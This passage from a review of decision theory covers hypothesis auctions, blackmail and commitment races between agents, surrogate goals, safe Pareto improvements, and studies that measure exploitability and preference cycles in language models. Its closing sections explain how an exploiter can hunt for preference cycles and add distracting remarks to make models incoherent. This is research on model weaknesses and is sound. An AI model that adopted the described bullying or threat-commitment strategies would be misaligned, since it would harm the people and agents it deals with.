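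Suppose that at step t the agent can take a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, or take a sure reward that alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. If a hypothesis recommends the sure reward and promises exactly that amount, the agent always gets what was promised when it follows the recommendation. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so its estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure reward. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than this promise or any other promise below 0.5. In the long run, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.5 when the sure reward is 0.3, and at least 0.6 when it is 0.6. Because the agent can't overestimate, it must earn an average of 0.55, which it can do only by almost always betting in the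 first case and taking the sure reward in the second.

The promises are necessary because some hypotheses may get harder tests than others. If an agent judged hypotheses by their average reward and tested the best one only when every option was poor, a worse hypothesis could have a higher average.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can meet these conditions by constructing an agent that holds an auction for each decision. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses that bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance in every round, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

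In one version, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 24 after a million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 a round. But suppose hypothesis 1 always promises and delivers 0.5, while hypothesis 10 could deliver 0.9. Hypothesis 10 can't outbid hypothesis 1 until it has saved 0.5 from its allowance, which takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds. If the designers replace n with √n, this takes only about 660 rounds, but the limit on average overestimation over the first million rounds rises to about 0.0033 a round. Oesterheld and colleagues' conditions permit both versions, so the designers have to choose between them.

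The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, always recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would have no reason to reject it.

### What the theory implies for action

If an efficient program can identify an option that guarantees at least a certain reward, and can calculate that reward, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least as high. This protects the agent from repeated losses that it could avoid by taking that option. If the options are lotteries whose expected rewards an efficient program can calculate, the agent also learns to do at least as well on average as the best lottery. Oesterheld and colleagues don't assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

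Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a choice that an all-knowing agent could not make consistently. One option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew that it would choose the first option, it would prefer the second, and vice versa. A rational agent in their sense learns to choose the first option almost every time, because the second gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

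That agent does badly by regret, a common standard for learning from repeated decisions that compares the agent's reward with what its best option would have given. Each time it takes 0.5, the other option would have given 1. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a standard and give another example to show why. In this example, the rewards depend on the agent's program, and both options give more if the agent is likely to choose A. An agent that always chooses A gets 0.75 but has regret, because B would have given 1. An agent that always chooses B gets only 0.25 and has no regret, because A would have given the same.

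The theory leaves out a lot that matters to designers. The agent considers only its present reward, so it doesn't plan ahead. It must also keep testing hypotheses that predict high enough rewards, even if testing one means doing something irreversible. The theory assumes bounded utility without justifying it, since it restricts rewards to between 0 and 1. The agent would learn to refuse a mugger who came back every day and never kept his word, but the guarantees don't cover a mugger who comes only once, because they all concern the long run.

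Two such agents can also play against each other. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets nothing. A player can secure 1/3 by always defecting, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each agent's long-run average will be at least that high. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1/3, some pair of rational agents settles arbitrarily close to it. Some rational agents can therefore sustain cooperation, whereas agents that minimise regret end up defecting.

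In the pair that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, the agents coordinate their tests so that whenever one tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting, the other defects too. The hypothesis then earns only 1/3, less than it predicted, so the first agent has a reason to reject it. The proof shows that cooperation is compatible with the theory, but not that two agents with different designers would cooperate.

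The result also allows very unequal outcomes. Suppose one agent always cooperates, while the other cooperates 52% of the time and defects 48% of the time. The first averages 0.52 × 2/3, or about 0.35, and the second about 0.83. Both averages exceed the 1/3 that an agent can secure by always defecting, though the first only barely, so some pair of rational agents settles close to this pattern.

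## Threats and extortion

An agent that no bookmaker can exploit may still pay anyone who threatens it. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bb each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. If Bob believes her, he pays, because refusing would cost him $10,000.

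Bob can be exploited by people who can commit themselves to harming him, although his probabilities may be coherent and he has not made a cycle of trades. This is a different kind of exploitation from a money pump, whose victim could have kept what it had by refusing every offer. Once Alice has made her threat, Bob loses something whatever he does.

### What counts as a threat

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, calls a threat contrived if the threatened action would not have occurred had no threat been possible. Alice's threat is contrived because pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. If she had already been going to press it to ruin a business rival, she would be warning Bob and offering not to press it for a price. An umbrella seller who keeps his umbrella unless the walker pays is making an ordinary offer, because he would have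 kept it anyway.

This comparison matters because refusing to pay can prevent harm only when the threatener acts in the hope of payment. If Alice was going to press the button anyway, refusing costs Bob $9,000 and deters nobody.

Some cases don't fit neatly on either side:

- Mixed motives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Alice would press the button out of spite. If Bob always refuses, he loses $2,000 on average, so he does better to pay her $1,000, although four times out of five she would have left him alone.
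- Earlier steps. A company builds a noisy factory beside Bob's house, hoping he will pay it to close. Once the factory is running at a profit, the company would keep it open without any hope of payment, but it would never have built it. The answer depends on how far back we remove the hope.
- Resignations. An employee who would stay if asking for a raise were impossible, but says she will leave without one, is making a contrived threat. Most people would call it bargaining.
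- Criminal law. Prisons are expensive, and a state that could not influence anyone's behaviour would have less reason to run them. Deterrent punishment is therefore at least partly a threat, and an agent that ignored every threat would ignore the law.

The definition therefore identifies where refusal might work, not which demands are wrong. Designers who want an agent to dislike giving in to blackmail need a definition precise enough to program. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that such an agent should still be willing to bribe some enemies to become allies.

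### When refusal removes the incentive

In a 1959 lecture published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off. If Bob refuses, Alice can save $500 by not pressing the button. Her threat works only if she can convince him that she will press it anyway, for example by connecting the button to a machine that checks her bank account.

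Suppose she can do this. Their gains and losses are then:

| | Bob pays | Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes the threat | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |
| Alice makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice expects Bob to refuse with probability r, the threat is worth 1,000(1 − r) − 500r = 1,000 − 1,500r dollars to her on average. She expects to lose money if r is above 2/3. Bob can therefore deter her by refusing 70% of the time, which makes the threat worth −$50. If she threatens him anyway, he loses 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 10,000 = $7,300 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses.

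Cheap threats are harder to deter. If pressing the button costs Alice only $10, Bob has to refuse over 99% of the time to deter her. If pressing it is worth more to her than it costs, Bob can't deter her by refusing, however often he does it.

Alice also has to know Bob's policy. Suppose she can't tell him apart from other people, nine in ten of whom pay. Threatening a stranger is then worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $500 = $850 to her, so she threatens everyone. Bob's refusal costs him $10,000 without preventing any threats, even though Alice would stop if everybody refused.

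### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Bob would want to commit to refusing before Alice decides whether to threaten him. Once she has connected the machine, however, paying leaves him better off than refusing. Under updateless decision theory, he should still follow the policy that was best according to his prior. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a closely related rule. An agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and choose the output that would lead to the best outcome. An accurate prediction of the agent's decision also depends on that output.

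They compare this rule with two standard ones. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what an act would cause. Under evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news, whether or not the act causes anything.

"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory would pay once it saw that the program was running, and the blackmailer can predict this, so she starts it. An agent that follows functional decision theory would refuse, so a blackmailer who predicts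 perfectly would never start the program.

Whether the functional agent refuses to pay depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly expects it to pay. If she makes this error in 0.09% of cases, a policy of refusing costs the agent $900 on average. A policy of paying costs it $1,000, so it refuses even after receiving the letter. If her error rate is above 0.1%, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average, so the agent pays.

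XOR Blackmail illustrates a further weakness of evidential decision theory. An agent has heard that termites may have done $1,000,000 of damage to its house. An honest and accurate predictor sends it a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and it will not. An evidential agent pays because paying would prove that its house has no termites. But its policy affects only the cases in which the letter arrives, not whether there are termites, and agents that pay lose $1,000 whenever there are none.

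Levinstein and Soares use this case against the evidential rule in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). In an earlier version, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a trading program that follows the rule gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, an expected loss of $600,000. Once the letter arrives, refusing to pay would make the program certain of the scandal, so it would pay any sum below $150 million. By Elhauge's test, the letter isn't a threat, because its sender has no power over the scandal.

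### Is it rational to refuse?

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the theory's advice to refuse blackmailers is insane. Suppose you can stop a ruinous secret from getting out by paying $1 once, and you are certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. An agent that refuses to pay would probably never have been blackmailed, but you already have been, and you can no longer choose to avoid it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent that pays would have wanted to commit in advance to refusing, whereas an agent that follows their theory refuses without needing such a commitment.

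This is the same dispute as the one about resolute choice, except that it involves a prediction instead of a plan. Gustafsson's assumption that only the options still open matter would require you to pay.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives an example with higher stakes. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box, even though the bomb is certain to kill you. The justification is that a policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time and kills you with a probability of only 10^(−24), which is worthwhile unless you value your life at more than $10^26.

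Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that functional agents end up with more utility. Schwarz replies that among agents that have already received the blackmail letter, those that pay do better. Functional agents do better when we also count the cases where they never receive a letter, as an engineer would. But an engineer would choose a different design in a world where somebody punished functional agents. Yudkowsky and Soares set such cases aside as unfair because they think the outcome should depend only on what an agent does, not on how it decides, though they have no formal definition of fairness.

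Another difficulty is deciding when a prediction depends on the agent's decision. MacAskill notes that a predictor might go only by whether a person is Scottish or English. If a blackmailer does this, one person's refusal won't change her prediction, and a functional agent will probably pay. Even if the predictor simulates the agent in detail, it may be unclear whether the simulation and the agent run the same algorithm. MacAskill compares two calculators that differ only in that one shows a minus sign wherever the other shows none. Whether they do the same calculation depends on what people take the sign to mean.

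Schwarz suggests changing the utility function instead. If an agent would rather see its blackmailer ruined than keep its secret, refusing is its best act under causal decision theory, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. This is a simpler way to build an agent that refuses, but the agent must really have the vengeful preference, so it will also refuse when the blackmailer has made a mistake and paying would do much less harm.

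### Pascal's mugger again

The mugger who will kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars is making a threat in Elhauge's sense if he would otherwise leave them alone. A policy of refusal then has an obvious appeal, and Mowshowitz's worry about rewarding people for naming large numbers is one way of putting it. (Bostrom's mugger promises a reward, so refusing him might discourage liars but can't prevent any harm.)

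This is not enough, as the arithmetic of Mechanical Blackmail shows. The functional agent refused there because the chance of suffering the harm anyway was below $1,000 / $1,000,000. If five dollars are worth half a millionth of a life and the mugger threatens N lives, the same reasoning supports refusing only if his error rate is below 5 × 10^(−7) / N. For a googolplex lives, no reasonable estimate of his skill at prediction could put his error rate that low.

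A policy of paying has enormous risks too, because it may attract more muggers, and some of them may kill their victims after being paid. The agent has to compare two tiny probabilities of vast harm and choose the policy with the slightly smaller one. It may well refuse to pay, but remote hypotheses still determine its choice.

A commenter in *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* observes that an agent that is vulnerable to Pascal's mugger can also mug itself, by thinking of the hypothesis without a mugger to suggest it. If that hypothesis describes a law of nature instead of a person, refusing has no deterrent effect.

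A policy of refusing all threats can't make the agent's expected-utility sums converge, because De Blanc's theorem applies to every policy.

### Opponents who commit first

A policy of refusal deters Alice only if she learns of it before she commits. If she has already connected her machine and thrown away the key, Bob's refusal costs him $10,000. Each of them therefore has a reason to commit before the other.

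Daniel Kokotajlo calls this *The Commitment Races problem*. He argues that agents that care only about consequences are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

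An agent can be "first" to commit without committing earlier in time. Another agent that predicts the commitment may have to adapt to it before anyone has acted, so thinking about the opponent can be a disadvantage. Agents may therefore commit while they still know very little.

Even agents that commit to resisting only unfair demands can end up in conflict if they have different standards of fairness. Suppose two agents must divide $100, of which A can use at most $60, and they get nothing if they disagree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both the same fraction of the most they could get, so A receives $37.50 and B $62.50. If A has committed to punishing anyone who offers it less than $50, and B has committed to punishing anyone who offers it less than $62.50, each will consider the other's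 demand unfair and they will have to carry out a fight that neither wanted.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee this problem, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they have had time to become wise. Human societies keep threats fairly rare, but an artificial agent can commit itself by altering its own code, and may not expect to meet the same opponents again. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

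The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could avoid the race by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

### Surrogate goals

If some threats will be made and carried out whatever the target does, designers can try to make them less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed one way to do this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it a surrogate goal in 2017.

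In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob makes the AI agent that handles his decisions care exactly as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same and is just as likely to succeed, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob is unharmed.

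A surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off, as a policy of refusal would, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob can also adopt one without knowing how likely she is to threaten him. But his agent gives in as often as before, so a surrogate goal limits the damage from failed threats while leaving the agent just as exploitable by successful ones.

The scheme makes several demands on Bob and Alice:

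- Alice must believe that the agent cares equally about both threats. This is difficult because Bob loses nothing when she burns money, and would like his agent to refuse such threats more often. If she suspects this, she will go back to the advertisements.
- She must have some reason to switch. If the agent treats both threats alike, she is indifferent between them. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, he has then changed how his agent responds to real threats.
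- The agent must not pursue the goal at other times, for example by spending Bob's money to stop strangers from burning theirs.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to build such a goal into language models and tested them on 101 scenarios. Further training and a three-step procedure both worked much better than describing the goal in the prompt. In the three-step procedure, a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and then responds to the translation without access to the original. The original is hidden because a model that knows no real harm will follow may be less inclined to give in. This procedure also had the fewest side effects.

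### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, and sometimes better off, however they would have played the original. The players therefore don't have to agree on how the original would have gone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a choice without this guarantee, in which Alice and Bob can either play Chicken or take $5 each. Whether they should take the money depends on who would have swerved.

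Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct one for a version of Chicken in which player 2 has an extra option, Concede. It gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Swerving is always better for player 2, so nobody expects player 2 to concede. But the players can agree to play a token game first, by writing "Dare" or "Swerve" on paper, and commit to acting on the result:

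| Choices (player 1, player 2) | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "Dare" and player 2 writes "Swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 units. The other outcomes in which at least one player writes "Swerve" work the same way, with transfers of 4 or 5 units. If both write "Dare", they actually dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, so each player's average payoff is −2.

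Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This changes only the unit and zero point of each player's utility, so it gives neither player a new reason to dare or swerve. Yet no result is worse for anyone, and a clash is much less harmful.

The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in labels, units and zero points. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally. This assumption is natural for agents that maximise expected utility, but it doesn't follow from the axioms, since Chicken has several stable ways of playing and something other than the payoffs may determine which one occurs. For example, a player who always swerves because a payoff of −9 looks frightening might drive straight if the same game were rescaled to make that payoff −2.

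Some games can't be improved in this way. If the original game has two outcomes that might occur in which neither player can gain without the other losing, the rescaling must leave the payoffs of both unchanged. A straight-line rescaling that keeps two different values fixed keeps all of them fixed, so it can't improve any other outcome. Payments between players help because they make more combinations of payoffs possible. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the result, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that an improvement exists in almost any game whose total payoff can vary.

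*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers players who submit programs that can respond to each other. The programs bargain as they otherwise would, but renegotiate if the result would be wasteful. Suppose two programs each demand 60% of a resource, and a fight would leave each side with 10%. If both contain a clause that accepts 40% each instead of a fight, they can keep their original demands and still avoid most of the loss.

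The clause works only if both programs contain it and having it doesn't lead either side to make larger initial demands. DiGiovanni (2026) also warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems or their overseers might make earlier commitments that rule out such agreements. For instance, a developer who forbids a system ever to change its values might also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal.

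## Measured coherence and exploitability in language models

Developers train a language model on text and on feedback about its answers, without specifying a prior or a utility function, so researchers have to infer its beliefs and preferences from what it says and does. They can still test whether its answers meet the constraints that Dutch books and money pumps are supposed to justify. There is good evidence that more capable models tend to answer more consistently. It doesn't follow that a model acts on a single utility function, or that a more consistent model is harder to exploit, and the evidence for both claims is much weaker.

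### Turning inconsistent forecasts into a profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probabilities of future events and treated the answers as prices. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them is certain to win. An imaginary trader can move either price from p to q. He then receives ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, and he pays when the figure is negative.

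The trader lowers both prices from 0.6 to 0.5. He loses 18.2 cents on the winning party (ln(0.5/0.6)) and gains 22.3 cents on the losing party (ln(0.5/0.4)), so he makes about 4 cents whoever wins. No other pair of prices guarantees him more. The arbitrage measure is this largest guaranteed profit, which is zero if the forecasts are consistent.

The measure penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation earn the trader about 1 cent, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 earn him almost 6 cents, although both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as a failure if the trader's profit is at least 1 cent.

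They tested eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and the models answered each one separately. The table gives results for the prediction-market questions. Its last column is the correlation, across forecasters, between the trader's profit and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

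| Relation | What consistency requires | o1-mini's failure rate | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 0.57 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 0.51 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% | 0.14 |
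| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% | 0.20 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 |
| Double conditional | The same for three statements | 30% | 0.78 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of its values given B and given not B, weighted by their probabilities | 47% | 0.20 |

The o1-mini model was among the best reasoning models of its time, yet it failed the negation check more often than it passed. Over all ten relations, the correlation between profit and error was 0.62 on the prediction-market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlation for the conditional check was high on both sets, but for negation it was −0.36 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues caution that they compared only a few forecasters, and that better models may simply be better at both tasks.

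A forecaster can also pass consistency checks without being accurate. One that always answers 50% passes the negation and paraphrase checks, though it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o mini by asking it related questions and replacing its answers with the trader's prices. This made it more consistent on the relations used for the repair, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other relations. A repair can also fail to remove the kind of inconsistency it targets. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that, reconciling each question with the next gives about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which still differ by about 0.1.

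*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports better results from reconciling a group of related forecasts at once, using the model's reasoning for each forecast as well as its probability. Both consistency and accuracy improved significantly.

### Newer models and irrelevant details

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events the next day, one at a time. They measured the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee for each dollar of tickets he buys or sells at the model's prices.

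In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833. If a ticket pays $1 when its outcome occurs, a bookmaker who buys a third of a ticket on the fall and a third on the rise from the model, and sells it a third of a ticket on the combination, makes (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3 dollars, or about 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

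The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models again tended to be more accurate. Newer models were not always more coherent, since OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, in August 2025, before several of the others came out. Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that the ranking holds for other prompts or for subjects other than stock returns.

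Further experiments suggest that GPT-OSS-120B can give more coherent answers than it does when asked about each event separately. Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the guaranteed profit almost to zero. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical on all five attempts.

Irrelevant remarks had the opposite effect, raising the profit by up to a factor of ten. The worst were a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" and another that the user felt optimistic. Mentioning a phone battery at 70%, or that morning's coffee, also made the forecasts significantly less coherent. None of these notes justifies giving probabilities that contradict each other, even if some might justify changing a forecast.

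Sensitivity to wording is a problem for the whole approach, because the axioms of probability apply to events, not to descriptions of them. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore tests whether a model gives the same event the same probability under different descriptions. In a related test on logic problems, *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of 350 groups of reworded problems and GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. Explicit reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4% but did not help GPT-5.4 overall.

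### Fitting a utility function to choices

The best-known study of language models' preferences is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model chooses each option.

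The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random number drawn from a bell curve with its own mean and variance. It assumes that the language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher number on that occasion. Suppose outcome x has a mean of 1, outcome y has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The difference has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. If utilities fitted to some of the choices predict the others well, the preferences are close to a single ranking. The test can fail because the researchers fix the list of outcomes in advance. Without that restriction, some utility function would fit any history of behaviour.

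The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires, even when they estimated the probabilities themselves.

Results from other tests of transitivity are less uniform. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 mostly transitive, with violations only in versions trained for conversation. When models judged long answers to questions in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), violation rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. That study left out triples in which the third choice could not complete a cycle, so its rates are not directly comparable with Mazeika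 and colleagues'.

### Criticisms of the fitted utilities

Pooling answers from both orders of the options can hide a model's bias toward one position. If a model always chose whichever option came first, the pooled answers would split evenly, and the fit would record indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated when they reworded the question, changed the labels, translated everything into six other languages or placed the question inside a software log. This shows that a model's average choices are stable, but not that a user who asks one version of the question once will get an answer that matches the average.

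Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a single ranking is the wrong way to model a language model's preferences. They tested seven open-weight models, the largest with about 35 billion parameters, on moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If choices come from one ranking with equal random noise on every item, and A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The models violated this rule more often than sampling error can explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

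This does not by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their model allows more noise on some outcomes than on others. If outcomes A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5, A beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. But Chawla and colleagues also found full cycles. Asked whom a runaway car should kill, GPT-OSS 20B tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. No choice of variances can produce such a cycle, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

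A model that switches between transitive rankings can still show cyclic preferences overall. Suppose it follows the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times out of three. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicts a model's choices better than a single ranking does. They needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas but only one for Gemma 4 31B.

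They suggest that a model may contain several sets of values, learned from many authors. But they also needed almost five rankings for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, which have only one correct ranking. The extra rankings in that case look more like confusion about facts than competing values. Their method was also less accurate on simulated data with five rankings than with four or fewer.

### From answers to actions

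Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict more than multiple-choice answers, but the models only had to state their choices, not act on them.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, up to GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models chose between two questions to answer or two pieces of professional work to begin, and then had to do the task they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices among the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles.

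Some models strongly tended to choose the option in a particular position, which creates cycles. When Wang and colleagues excluded these models, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional work it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no relationship in the 13 remaining models. They consider the results for all the models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model, but a declining habit of choosing by position is not much evidence that a model's goals become more unified as it improves.

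The models did have consistent preferences about work. They chose the longer of two tasks more often when it was creative than when it was tedious, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. However, preferring one task to another need not affect how hard a model works. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives to perform better and found no reliable effect.

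How closely a model's choices match its stated values also depends on the test. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared general principles with decisions in detailed scenarios, such as a trolley heading for five people. Wang and colleagues object that these decisions were hypothetical, so the study compared two kinds of statement. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the way researchers ask for preferences affects the size of the gap they find between stated values and choices.

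In narrower settings, models can act much as decision theory recommends. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts that paid off only if the model completed a task, and found that their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found coherent choices about economic content, but irrelevant features of the menu could still affect those choices. A model that weighs risks sensibly within each menu may therefore contradict itself from one menu to the next. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a test that could detect such contradictions. The test asks for a probability and a decision together, and presents the decision as a bet, a trade or a choice between a flat fee and payment by results.

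### Is a more consistent model harder to exploit?

There is direct evidence that language models are exploitable. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues constructed both Dutch books and money pumps against them in 2025. He also describes research in which models violated the axioms of expected utility less often when they reasoned longer.

A low rate of cycles among random triples of outcomes offers little protection against an exploiter who can search for them. Mazeika and colleagues' list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million triples. If 1% of these form cycles, about 207,000 do, and the exploiter needs only one. Many of these cycles may involve near-ties, on which the model would pay very little to trade, but he can look for the most profitable ones, just as the attackers of Go programs looked for the positions their opponents handled worst.

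Adding forecasting questions to Andrews and Sarkar's list cannot reduce an exploiter's guaranteed profit and may increase it, so a score of zero on 14 questions might not stay at zero with a fifteenth. An exploiter who writes the questions can also include whatever irrelevant remarks confuse the model most.

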